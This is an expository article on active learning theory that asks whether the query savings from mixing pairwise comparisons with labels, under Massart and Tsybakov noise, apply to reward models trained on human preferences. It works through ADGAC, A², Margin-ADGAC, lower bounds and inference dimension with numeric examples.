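# Whether the query savings of pairwise comparisons carry over to noisy human preferences for reward models

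## Labels, comparisons, noise conditions and reward models

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators can give an absolute judgement of one answer, such as whether it is acceptable, which is called a label, or they can choose the better of two answers, which is called a comparison.

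Theorists have proved that a learning algorithm that can ask for both labels and pairwise comparisons can need far fewer labels, and sometimes fewer questions in total, even when the people who answer make mistakes. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the central result. Its motivating examples come from materials science and medicine. A materials scientist may be unable to predict a new compound's exact properties but still know which of two recipes looks more promising, and a doctor may find it easier to say which of two patients is sicker than to measure how sick either one is. Reward modelling looks like a similar case, but whether it is one depends on what the theorems assume about wrong answers and on what a reward model has to learn.

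### Active learning and the price of a question

In ordinary supervised learning, which theorists call passive, the algorithm learns from a random sample that someone has labeled. Labeling can take a lot of work. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that the image collection ImageNet took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years to label. In active learning, the algorithm chooses each item to ask about based on the answers so far.

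The standard example is learning a threshold. Suppose answers lie on a line from worst to best, and every answer beyond some unknown point is acceptable. A passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to place the threshold so that at most a fraction ε of answers falls on the wrong side. An active learner can request a label for the middle answer, discard half the line, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.001, the active learner needs roughly ten labels and the passive learner roughly a thousand.

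A learner's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach error ε, with at most a small probability δ of failure. This measure does not count unlabelled items, because the learner usually starts with a practically unlimited pool of them, a protocol that *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) describes in detail. Xu and colleagues add a comparison complexity, and define total query complexity as the sum of the two. This sum weights comparisons and labels equally, although the motivation for using comparisons is that they are easier to obtain.

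The standard for measuring error is the best possible classifier, h\*, which labels an item x positive whenever the probability η(x) that x receives a positive label is at least 1/2. For example, if 60% of annotators would accept an answer, h\* labels it acceptable, even though 40% of annotators' labels would differ from that. The learner chooses a classifier from a fixed class, and the theorems on Massart and Tsybakov noise below assume that this class contains h\*.

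How hard the class is to learn depends on two numbers. One is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of items that the rules can label in all 2^d possible ways. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals have d = 2.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how well a learner can narrow down its questions. For a given share r, consider all rules that differ from h\* on at most that share of items, and the region of items on which any two of these rules disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that region's share of items to r. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives θ for some simple cases. For thresholds on a uniform line, θ is 2, since the threshold can move by r in either direction. For an interval of width w, θ is the larger of 1/w and 4, so an interval that covers 1% of the line has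 θ = 100. This is because a tiny interval anywhere else on the line differs from the true one on barely more than 1% of items, so the learner can't safely ignore any region. For flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere, with items spread evenly over its surface, θ grows like √d.

### Adversarial, Massart and Tsybakov noise

The adversarial condition limits only the total amount of error. A share ν of labels contradicts h\*, and these errors may fall anywhere, including all where they do the most harm. Under this condition, Xu and colleagues need ν to be at most a constant times ε, so learning a classifier that is wrong on 1% of items requires labels that are wrong only about 1% of the time. For comparisons, the corresponding error rate ν′ is the probability that a comparison of two random items ranks a truly negative item above a truly positive one. Ranking two acceptable answers in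 the wrong order does not increase ν′.

Massart noise requires the answer on each item to be correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ, for some fixed λ > 0. If λ = 0.25, annotators are right at least three times in four on even the hardest item. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, consider this condition too rigid for much real data, because blurry images and ambiguous texts are harder to annotate than clear ones.

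Tsybakov noise lets answers come arbitrarily close to a coin flip, provided that this is rare. An exponent κ ≥ 1 fixes how rare, and the literature states the condition in two forms. One is about the cost of being wrong:

err(h) − err(h\*) ≥ μ · Pr[h(X) ≠ h\*(X)]^κ for every rule h in the class,

where err(h) is the probability that h contradicts a label and μ > 0 is a constant. The other form counts the items near a coin flip, for κ > 1:

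Pr[ |η(X) − 1/2| < t ] ≤ C · t^(1/(κ−1)) for every t > 0.

On an item with η = 1/2 + m, h\* is wrong with probability 1/2 − m and a rule that disagrees with it is wrong with probability 1/2 + m, so disagreeing adds 2m to the probability of error. This increase is small only when the label is close to a coin flip, so a cap on the share of such items gives a lower bound on the excess error from disagreeing with h\*. Massart noise is the case κ = 1.

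The table shows what different values of the exponent κ allow. The row for κ = 1 assumes λ = 0.25. The other rows use the smallest constant C for which the condition can hold, 2^(1/(κ−1)), so real data with the same κ may be worse.

| κ | Items whose majority answer comes back less than 60% of the time | Less than 51% of the time | Least excess error of a rule that differs from h\* on 10% of items | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) at ε = 0.1 |
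|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | up to 20% | up to 2% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 3 | up to 45% | up to 14% | 0.03% | 10,000 |

The last column gives the factor by which noise multiplies the number of labels. To get all but a share ε of items right, a learner has to correctly label items whose answers are biased away from a coin flip by only about ε^(κ−1). Detecting a bias of size t takes on the order of 1/t² answers, so the factor is (1/ε)^(2κ−2). At κ = 1 the factor is 1 and only logarithmic terms remain, while at κ = 3 each halving of ε multiplies the number of labels by sixteen.

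The two forms are not equivalent, and the difference matters for active learning. The coin-flip form implies the cost form, but the reverse holds only if the cost form applies to every possible classifier. If it applies only to classifiers in the class, it is a weaker assumption, which Hanneke and Yang call the Bernstein class condition. They show that for some classes, under this weaker assumption, the number of labels needed grows at the same rate for active and passive learning, apart from logarithmic factors. Under the coin-flip form, active learning always needs fewer labels. Xu and colleagues state their condition in the cost form, for classifiers in the class, but prove their main theorem from the coin-flip form, so it is safest to read their result as assuming that form.

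For comparisons, the same definition applies to pairs, with an exponent κ′ such that the share of pairs within t of an even split is at most a constant times t^(1/(κ′−1)). A comparison is correct if it gives the true order of the pair, whatever the labels of its members, so κ′ reflects close calls between two acceptable answers that ν′ excludes.

### Two conventions that change the exponents

Many papers write the noise exponent as α, but its definition varies. Hanneke and Yang and Hanneke, Wang and Xu use α = 1/κ in their papers of 2014 and 2026. In the coin-flip form of the condition in Hanneke's 2011 paper, α is the power of t, so α = 1/(κ−1). A condition with α = 1/2 thus means κ = 2 in the 2014 and 2026 papers but κ = 3 in the 2011 paper. Under both definitions, a larger α, or equivalently a smaller κ, means cleaner data.

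The other trap is the measure of error. Xu and colleagues count disagreement ε, the share of items on which the learned classifier differs from h\*. Much of the literature counts excess error e = err(h) − err(h\*), which is never larger and can be much smaller, because mistakes on near coin flips cost little. The cost form of the Tsybakov condition gives the exchange rate: a classifier with excess error e = μ · ε^κ or less has disagreement of at most ε. Substituting, and ignoring constants,

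(1/ε)^(2κ−2) = (1/e)^(2−2/κ).

With κ = 2, a disagreement ε of 10% corresponds to an excess error e of about 1%, so 1/ε² and 1/e both come to 100. The two bounds are the same for κ = 2, although 1/e looks far smaller if the reader doesn't convert between disagreement and excess error.

Even without comparisons, choosing which examples to label can reduce the number of labels needed. To reach excess error e, passive learning needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ)) · (1/e)^(2−1/κ) labels. Hanneke and colleagues removed the last logarithmic factor from that rate in 2026, closing a gap that had been open for two decades. Active learning lowers the exponent to 2 − 2/κ at best. For κ = 2 and e = 1%, the factor that depends on e falls from 1,000 to 100.

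The conversion also corrects the estimate of how many labels comparisons save. Xu and colleagues compare their method with an earlier label-only method that needs about dθ · (1/ε)^(2κ−2) labels. Their method removes both d and θ from the label count, up to logarithmic factors, because the comparisons sort the items and labels are needed only to find a threshold. However, Hanneke and Yang had already shown that in the noisier regime (κ ≥ 2) a better label-only method avoids the factor θ. It needs about d · (1/e)^(2−2/κ) labels for any class of VC dimension d, which converts to d · (1/ε)^(2κ−2) and matches the label-only lower bound that Xu and colleagues cite. In this regime, comparisons therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of about d, which is still large for a rich class but smaller than dθ.

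### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward modelling starts from a specific assumption about how people compare. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a score r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_i − r_j is the reward gap. The formula depends only on this gap, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant. The higher-scoring item is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, while a gap of 0 gives an even split. Because answers are noisiest for close pairs, Massart noise would rule out any pair with a gap near zero, and Tsybakov noise would only require such pairs to be rare.

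Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training procedure. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They feed it a prompt with the response that the annotator chose, then the same prompt with the response that the annotator rejected, and adjust the model to reduce the loss

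−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is the same as finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

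Labels play a small part in training reward models. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response over another on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to a simple choice between the two. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of preference in the loss, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns. Ratings of single responses also exist, mostly as side information, as do thumbs-up buttons in chat products. Outcome reward models, which are related to standard reward models, do learn from labels alone. Developers train them on solutions that are each independently marked correct or incorrect. Lambert calls this a relatively niche area.

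In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the learner must classify items by predicting their labels, and it uses cheap comparisons to reduce the number of labels it needs for training. In reward modelling, comparisons are both the training signal and what the model must predict. Reducing the number of labels by a factor of d is therefore of little use to a team that collects no labels.

The two settings also count mistakes differently. Suppose a reward model scores every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one but orders the acceptable ones at random. Used as a classifier, with the threshold between the two groups, it makes no errors (ε = 0). Used to predict preferences between two acceptable answers, it does no better than chance. Such pairs do occur in practice. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two responses with very similar content.

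## How sorting by comparisons reduces labelling to a threshold search

Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with portraits. A label records whether the person is older than 30, and a comparison records which of two people looks older. Once comparisons have sorted the portraits by age, an active learner only has to find where 30 falls in the order. This takes few labels, however hard it would be to write a rule that predicts age from a photograph.

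### Sorting, grouping and searching

The procedure's name, ADGAC, stands for Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons. "Adversarial" refers to the noise condition: ADGAC assumes a limit on the comparison error rate ν′ and nothing about where the errors fall. It takes a set of unlabelled items and returns a label for every one of them. Xu and colleagues give these steps:

1. Sort the items with Quicksort. The algorithm picks an item at random, has annotators compare every other item with it, puts the higher-ranked items on one side and the lower-ranked ones on the other, and then does the same within each side.
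2. Cut the sorted list into groups, each holding a share ε/2 of the items.
3. Go to the middle group, draw k of its items at random, ask for a label on each, and take the majority.
4. If the majority is positive, discard all higher groups. If it is negative, discard this group and all lower ones. Repeat from step 3 with the groups that remain, until only one is left.
5. Label everything above the last group positive and everything below it negative. Give the items in the last group that group's majority label.

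Suppose a team has 1,000 answers from a language model, 620 unacceptable and 380 acceptable, and that ε = 0.1, which allows up to 100 wrong final labels. ADGAC forms 20 groups of 50. If the sort is perfect, groups 1 to 12 contain only unacceptable answers, group 13 contains 20 unacceptable and 30 acceptable ones, and the rest contain only acceptable ones. Suppose also that each label is correct with probability 0.75 (Massart noise with λ = 0.25) and that k = 25.

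ADGAC first visits group 10 and gets a negative majority, then group 15 and gets a positive one, then group 13. Labels in group 13 are positive only 55% of the time, so the majority could be positive or negative. If it is positive, ADGAC checks group 12, stops at group 13 and labels all of it acceptable, which makes 20 errors. If it is negative, ADGAC checks group 14, stops there and labels all of group 13 unacceptable, which makes 30 errors. Both totals are well within the limit of 100. A wrong majority would cause many errors only in a group far from the boundary, where it is rare. With 25 labels that are each correct with probability 0.75, the majority is wrong about once in 300 votes.

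This search took four visits and 100 labels. With 20 groups, no search takes more than five visits, so ADGAC never uses more than 125 labels. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the list, because even a million answers would form 20 groups, of 50,000 each.

### Why the search needs groups

A binary search over single items would take only about ten labels for 1,000 answers. But with noisy labels, the first label would be wrong up to a quarter of the time, and the search would then discard the half of the list that contains the boundary. Asking 25 people about the same item would fix that, but it would not help if the item were in the wrong place in the list, as some will be when humans make the comparisons.

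Human comparisons can depend on which item comes first, so ADGAC randomizes the order of presentation. They can also be intransitive. Suppose annotators rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. No ordering agrees with all three answers, and Quicksort's result depends on which item it picks first. Picking A gives the order C, A, B from top to bottom. Picking B gives A, B, C, and picking C gives B, C, A.

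Now suppose that only A is acceptable. Then one of the three comparisons, the one that put C above A, counts as an error towards ν′. The three possible orders place one, zero and two unacceptable answers above A, an average of one. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Ailon and Mohri that generalises this result. Averaged over Quicksort's random choices, the number of pairs in which it places an unacceptable answer above an acceptable one equals the number of such pairs that annotators would get wrong if they compared them all.

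The usual guarantees for learning from a finite sample can fail if a learner skips the sort and accepts every answer that annotators rank above one reference answer near the boundary. Comparisons need not follow any order, so the set of answers ranked above the reference could be almost any set, and the class of such rules can have infinite VC dimension.

With groups, a few misplaced items don't matter, because each group is judged by its majority. A counting argument proves that the search works. If an early group had an acceptable majority and a later one had an unacceptable majority, at least 25 × 25 = 625 pairs in the example would be in the wrong order. If the sort leaves fewer misordered pairs than that, the majorities must be unacceptable up to some point in the list and acceptable after it, which is what a binary search needs. A similar count shows that at most one group can be badly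 mixed. Both arguments require ν′ to be very small, on the order of ε^(2κ) times δ.

### How many labels each group needs

Under Tsybakov noise, some items have labels that are close to coin flips, and these items can be concentrated in one group. The proof therefore sets a margin t, of order ε^(κ−1), small enough that items within t of a coin flip make up at most a quarter of any group. In every group that is not badly mixed, a random label then agrees with the true majority with probability at least 1/2 + t/4. To detect such a small bias, k has to grow with the noise factor (1/ε)^(2κ−2). The binary search visits only a few groups, so the total number of labels grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

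For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, k is about 100 at κ = 2 and about 10,000 at κ = 3. A group can't supply more labels than it has items, so the pool must hold at least on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−1) items, as a reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues pointed out. With groups of size ε/2 times the pool, k = 100 requires 2,000 items and k = 10,000 requires 200,000, all of which must be sorted even though few are labelled.

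Another reviewer noted that the algorithm has to know κ in advance. This matters in practice because k is set before anyone has seen the labels. Suppose a team sets k = 25 on the assumption that annotators are right 75% of the time, but in one of the groups the search visits they are right only 60% of the time. The majority in that group would be wrong about 15% of the time, rather than the 0.3% the team expected. With k = 100, it would be wrong about 2% of the time.

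When label errors are adversarial, k can stay small whatever ε is, but only because the proof requires errors to be rare. Labels can contradict h\* on at most ε/64 of the items, which is about one in 640 for ε = 0.1.

### What the sort costs

Quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items, so the example requires 125 labels and about 11,000 comparisons in total. Whether this saves effort depends on how much effort a comparison takes relative to a label.

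The cheapest alternative is to label each of the 1,000 answers once. ADGAC uses 875 fewer labels than this but adds 11,000 comparisons, so it saves money only if a comparison costs less than about 8% of what a label costs. However, single labels would be wrong up to 25% of the time, while ADGAC's guaranteed error rate is at most 10%. The team would need seven annotators per answer, or 7,000 labels, to get below 10% by voting on each answer separately. Compared with that, ADGAC saves money if a comparison costs less than about 60% of what a label costs.

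Longer lists make the condition harder to meet, because the number of comparisons per item grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Sorting a million items takes about 25 million comparisons, or 25 per item instead of 11. A comparison must then cost less than 4% of the price of a label to save money over single labelling, and less than 28% to save money over voting.

The motivating cases, materials science and medicine, easily meet this condition because a label there can require a laboratory experiment or an invasive test, while a comparison can take only an expert's glance. It is less clear that the condition holds when both questions take a few seconds of reading. Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, asked 50 people to judge pairs of handwritten Japanese characters, each of which was one of two similar-looking letters. The participants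 rated how hard it was to say which character was easier to read, compared with naming the characters directly. On a scale from 1 (comparing is easier) to 5 (comparing is harder), with 3 meaning equally hard, the average was 2.75, so comparing was only slightly easier. The study measured difficulty rather than cost, and it asked which character was easier to read rather than which was more likely to be positive, but the result doesn't suggest a twelvefold difference in cost.

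Cui and Sato also object that most of the sorting is wasted. To label an answer, a learner only needs to know which side of the threshold it falls on, so the order of two clearly acceptable answers is irrelevant. Their method uses no labels. It first runs a tournament, comparing items in pairs by how uncertain they are, to find the t most uncertain items, which stand in for the threshold. It then compares every other item with these t items and takes a majority vote.

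The number of comparisons per item now grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the list's length, but it isn't always small. The t that Cui and Sato derive depends on how often comparisons are wrong. At an error rate of 40%, t is 35, so 1,000 items would take about 34,000 comparisons in the second stage alone, three times as many as Quicksort. At an error rate of 10%, t is 3, and the second stage would take about 3,000 comparisons.

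Cui and Sato also tested Xu and colleagues' sort-then-label method on the handwritten characters, and it did badly. In one experiment, 20 annotators labelled 50 images, and Cui and Sato simulated comparisons from the share of annotators who chose each letter. Ties made up 24% of these comparisons, and the method gave inconsistent results even after tuning. Another experiment used real comparisons from ten annotators on 25 images. The method's accuracy there fell as the number of images grew, because the budget then covered only a small part of each group.

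These tests are far outside the conditions of the theorem. With k = 25 and ε = 0.1, groups must hold at least 25 items, which requires a pool of 500. The ties are also less harmful than they may seem. With 20 annotators, an image can have only 21 different scores, and two images that everyone reads as the same letter can tie without affecting the labels. The experiments do show that the method has little benefit for small sets of items.

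### From a labelled list to a learned rule

ADGAC labels a given list of items. To learn a rule that also works on new items, Xu and colleagues put it inside A², an existing active learner that normally relies on labels alone. A² starts with every rule in the class and works in rounds. In each round it draws a fresh pool of items and keeps only those on which the remaining rules disagree, since the others can't help to choose between the rules. It obtains labels for these items, removes every rule that contradicts too many of the labels, and halves the permitted error for the next round. In the combined method, A²-ADGAC, ADGAC provides the labels in each round.

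Cui and Sato ran this loop on a toy problem, with their own labelling method in place of ADGAC. They generated 10,000 points in a plane and used 1,000 lines through the origin as the candidate rules. On average, 674 lines remained after the first round, 526 after the second and 197 after the third. The average accuracy of the remaining lines rose from 97.0% to 99.3% and then 99.8%.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the last round of A²-ADGAC needs a pool of d/ε + (1/ε)^(2κ−1) items. With ε = 0.1, κ = 2, d = 100 and θ = 2, that is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 items. The surviving rules disagree on about θε, or 20%, of the pool, so ADGAC has about 400 items to sort. It needs about 100 labels to find the threshold among them.

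In general, A²-ADGAC needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−2) labels and (1/ε)^(2κ−2)θ + dθ queries in total. Xu and colleagues compare this with (1/ε)^(2κ−2)dθ for the earlier label-only method. With comparisons, the noise factor (1/ε)^(2κ−2) is added to the class complexity d instead of multiplied by it, although θ still multiplies both. The table shows the effect for the same values of ε, d and θ.

| κ | Labels with comparisons | Total queries with comparisons | Queries with labels only |
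|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 202 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20,200 | 2,000,000 |

The entries are orders of magnitude, not exact query counts, because both the comparison and label-only figures omit logarithmic factors. With the logarithm included, sorting 400 items with Quicksort takes about 3,700 comparisons.

At κ = 1 the total number of questions doesn't fall, because comparisons replace almost all the labels at a rate of about one comparison per label. The same is true when label errors are adversarial. The total falls only when many labels are close to coin flips. The learner then needs many labels per decision, and sorting first leaves it with one hard decision, where to put the threshold, instead of about d.

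In the noisy cases too, the saving in total queries depends on θ. When κ ≥ 2, the label count of Hanneke and Yang's better label-only method does not depend on θ, which lowers the label-only figure at κ = 2 from 20,000 to 10,000. The total for A²-ADGAC still depends on θ, and for some classes this cancels the saving. For an interval that covers 1% of a line, d = 2 and θ = 100. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 2, the label-only method needs about 200 labels, whereas A²-ADGAC needs about 100 labels and more than 10,000 comparisons. As a rule, comparisons reduce the total only if θ is well below both d and (1/ε)^(2κ−2).

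### Why the outer learner must expect adversarial noise

Xu and colleagues explain why placing ADGAC inside a learner designed for Tsybakov noise would lose the saving, even though the annotators' labels have that kind of noise. A Tsybakov learner would need about dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−1) items, or 200,000 with the values above. ADGAC guarantees that at most a share ε of its labels are wrong, which here allows 20,000 errors. Many of those errors form a block next to the threshold in which ADGAC has given every item the same wrong label, so they do not behave like random noise in which each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

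A Tsybakov learner could use such labels only after annotators had relabelled the wrong ones. Relabelling would take about 20,000 labels, as many as the learner would need without comparisons.

A version of A² for adversarial noise does not have this difficulty, because it assumes only that the number of errors is small. The majority votes in ADGAC have already dealt with the Tsybakov noise, so A² receives mostly correct labels with a limited number of errors in unknown places. A² keeps h\* in every round because h\* never disagrees with more labels than the limit allows.

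### An efficient version for halfspaces

A²-ADGAC has to keep track of every surviving rule, which is usually impossible. Cui and Sato give the example of images with 784 pixels and ten possible weights for each pixel, which allow 10^784 linear rules. Xu and colleagues therefore also present Margin-ADGAC, which works for halfspaces, the rules that divide the space of items with one flat boundary.

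Margin-ADGAC keeps only its current best boundary. In each round it draws new items, selects those in a narrow band around that boundary, and has ADGAC label them. It then fits a new boundary close to the old one by minimising the hinge loss, which penalises items on the wrong side and those only just on the right side. The hinge loss is convex, so it is quick to minimise. The band narrows each round, and the learner's questions concentrate where the boundary is still uncertain.

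The method needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−2) labels and (1/ε)^(2κ−2) + d queries in total, and these bounds no longer depend on θ. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and κ = 2, the total is about 200 queries. Under adversarial label noise, the earlier efficient method needed on the order of d² labels, or 10,000 for d = 100, while Margin-ADGAC needs about d queries, almost all of them comparisons.

The method requires the items' distribution to be isotropic and log-concave, which means it is centred at zero, spreads equally in all directions and has a single peak without heavy tails, like a standard normal distribution. The starting boundary must also point in a direction within 90 degrees of the true one.

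Xu and colleagues reject a simpler approach, in which a learner draws random pairs of items and treats the answer to each comparison as a label for the difference between the two items' feature vectors. They write that this can't work well in their setting without a further assumption about the noise in comparisons. Reward models take almost exactly this approach. When the output layer is linear, the reward gap is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' internal features, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies the assumption about noise.

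### What comparisons cannot supply

Even with a perfect ranking of 1,000 answers, we need labels to determine how many are acceptable. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves all comparisons unchanged but can change which answers lie above the threshold.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using a population of two items. One makes up a share 1 − 24ε of the population and is always positive. The other makes up the remaining 24ε, and its labels are positive with probability either 1/2 + ε^(κ−1) or 1/2 − ε^(κ−1). The first item is more likely to be positive in both cases, so every comparison gives the same answer and cannot distinguish them. The learner has to rely on labels for the second item, and needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−2) of them. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 2, the second item makes up 24% of the population and its labels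 are positive either 51% or 49% of the time. Telling these apart takes on the order of 10,000 labels.

Every algorithm needs at least this many labels, however many comparisons it makes and however accurate they are. Learning a one-dimensional threshold from labels requires the same number, and A²-ADGAC matches it up to logarithmic factors. Comparisons therefore remove the need for extra labels due to the complexity of the class, but not the need for labels due to ambiguous items near the threshold.

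The total number of queries also has a lower bound, on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−2) + d·log(1/ε). The first term is the number of labels needed to find the threshold. The second comes from the known minimum for learning from labels alone, which is about d·log(1/ε) even when all answers are correct. In that case, a learner can imitate a comparison by asking for both items' labels and ranking the positive one higher, so any algorithm that uses comparisons can be converted into a label-only algorithm with at most twice as many queries. The original algorithm must therefore also make on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries.

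That argument uses comparisons that give no information about two items with the same label. When comparisons also order such items reliably, a learner can sometimes deduce labels from them. The extent to which it can depends on a property of the class called its inference dimension.

Margin-ADGAC matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, as Xu and colleagues say. They say the same of A²-ADGAC, and its label bound does match, but its upper bound on total queries is larger than the lower bound by a factor of θ, so those two bounds agree only for classes in which θ is small.

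### Compared with labelling at random

Hanneke and colleagues established the optimal rate for passive learning in 2026. We can use it to separate the saving due to choosing the questions from the saving due to comparisons. When we convert the rate from excess error to disagreement, a passive learner needs on the order of d(1/ε)^(2κ−1) labels. The table again uses ε = 0.1, κ = 2 and d = 100.

| What the learner can do | Order of the number of labels | Example |
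|---|---|---|
| Label random items | d(1/ε)^(2κ−1) | 100,000 |
| Choose which items to label (κ ≥ 2) | d(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | 10,000 |
| Choose, and also ask for comparisons | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | 100 |

Choosing which items to label cuts the number of labels by a factor of 1/ε, and comparisons cut it by a further factor of d. The upper and lower bounds on the passive rate now match, so a better analysis of random labelling can't shrink the first saving by more than a constant factor.

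Like ADGAC, the passive algorithm divides the items into groups and treats each separately. ADGAC groups items by rank, while Hanneke and colleagues group them by how noisy their labels are. Their algorithm looks for two rules that make about equally many mistakes but disagree on many items. The labels on those items must be close to coin flips, because otherwise one of the two rules would be clearly worse. The algorithm sets these items aside as a noisier region and repeats the search within that region. The items left out of the noisier region at each stage have roughly Massart noise. The algorithm then returns a rule that does well in every region. It needs few regions, only about six with 1,000 labels for each unit of d.

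The result establishes how the number of labels grows, but it isn't practical, because the proof that the algorithm stays within its sample budget holds only for extremely large samples. At κ = 2, the proof requires about 8 × 10²⁵ × (d + log(1/δ)) labels, up to a constant.

Like ADGAC, the algorithm needs the noise parameters as input. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a passive learner could reach the optimal rate without them. This gap matters to a team collecting human judgements because κ describes how labels behave near the threshold, which the team can't locate until it has collected the labels.

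## Inferring labels from comparisons, with and without noise

ADGAC uses comparisons only to put items in order. If each item has numerical features and the labeling rule is a simple function of them, comparisons and labels for some items can logically determine the labels of others. Kane, Lovett and colleagues developed this idea in *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) for annotators who never make mistakes. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of labels but may need more than 1/ε comparisons, whereas Kane and colleagues look for cases in which the total number of questions grows only with log(1/ε).

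### Deducing labels in the plane

Suppose a language model's answers have two numerical features, length and technical detail, so each answer is a point in the plane. Each answer also has an unknown score, a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Annotators accept an answer if its score is positive, and when comparing two answers they choose the one with the higher score. The acceptable answers therefore lie on one side of a straight line.

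Annotators accept p = (1, 4), q = (2, 2) and r = (4, 1), and they rank q below the other two. The learner can now deduce that x = (3, 3) is acceptable without asking about it. Since x = p + r − q,

score(x) = score(p) + score(r) − score(q) ≥ score(q) > 0.

Labels alone would not determine whether x is accepted. For example, a rule that accepts every answer whose features add up to less than 5.5 accepts p, q and r but rejects x. The comparisons exclude this rule because it would give q the highest score of the three. More generally, comparisons let the learner accept everything inside the cone that starts at q and passes through p and r, rather than only the triangle between the three points.

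The algorithm of Kane and colleagues repeats this step. It draws 30 random items and asks for their labels. It then uses comparisons to find the acceptable item and the unacceptable item closest to the boundary, draws a cone from each, and labels everything inside the two cones. Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of labelling half of the remaining items. For a pool of 1,000 items, the upper bound on the expected total is about 1,200 questions, which is no better than labelling every item once. For a million items, the bound is about 2,400.

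### Inference dimension

The inference dimension of a class is the smallest number k such that, in any set of k items and under any rule in the class, the label of at least one item follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for thresholds on a line and 5 for half-planes. A short argument gives a weaker upper bound of 7 for half-planes. Among seven items, at least four have the same label. If those four are acceptable, the other three all lie on the same side of a line through the lowest-scoring one, so one of the three lies between the directions from that item to the other two, inside their cone.

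Suppose k is finite and the learner knows all the labels and comparisons for 4k random items, then draws one more. Among these 4k + 1 items, at least 3k + 1 have labels that follow from the rest, because the learner can keep setting aside deducible items as long as k remain. The new item is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the learner can deduce its label with probability at least 3/4. Each round therefore labels a large share of the remaining items, and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

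Kane and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over data distributions, the number of questions grows either logarithmically or at least linearly with 1/ε, depending on whether k is finite. If k is finite, the total is on the order of k·log k·log(n), where n is the number of labels a passive learner would need, about d/ε. If k is infinite, some distributions require at least on the order of 1/ε questions, so comparisons bring no exponential saving.

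For halfspaces in three or more dimensions, the number of questions can grow linearly with the number of items, even when the learner can ask for comparisons. For any n, Kane and colleagues construct n items and n + 1 halfspace rules in three dimensions. One rule accepts every item, and each of the others rejects exactly one. Each rule that rejects an item ranks the other items in the same order as the rule that accepts everything, so the learner can discover a rejected item only by asking about it. A question covers at most two items, so the learner needs at least n/2 questions.

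The construction is extreme because its scores grow by a large factor from each item to the next. If η is the ratio of the smallest distance from the boundary to the largest, the inference dimension is at most on the order of d·log(d)·log(1/η), which stays moderate even when η is tiny. For d = 3 and η of one in a million, the proof gives an upper bound of 180.

Limited precision in the features helps in the same way. Thirty yes/no features allow about a billion different items, and a learner with labels alone may have to ask about all of them. By Kane and colleagues' bound, a learner that can also ask for comparisons needs fewer than two million questions.

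### Well-behaved data

Real data rarely look like the worst case, but a learner that can only ask for labels may need many of them on more ordinary distributions too. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that even if the items follow a normal distribution, such a learner needs on the order of d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, which is hardly better than labelling at random. The exception is when its pool of items is exponentially large in d.

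The difficulty is finding rare examples. If only 1% of answers are acceptable, the learner needs about 100 labels to find the first one. In high dimensions two random items are nearly perpendicular, so finding one acceptable answer barely helps the learner find the next. The learner has to find about d acceptable answers before their average points in a useful direction. For d = 100, that takes on the order of 10,000 labels. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, half of the answers are acceptable and about d·log(1/ε) labels are enough.

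Comparisons reduce the hard case to the easy one, where the boundary passes through the centre. When the learner compares x with y, the constant in the score cancels, so the answer is the same as the label of x − y under such a boundary. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, use this to learn the boundary's direction from comparisons. They then order the items along that direction and find the threshold with a binary search. This takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions, or about 660 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01, and no other set of yes/no questions could improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Xu and colleagues rejected this approach for noisy comparisons, but reward models follow it.

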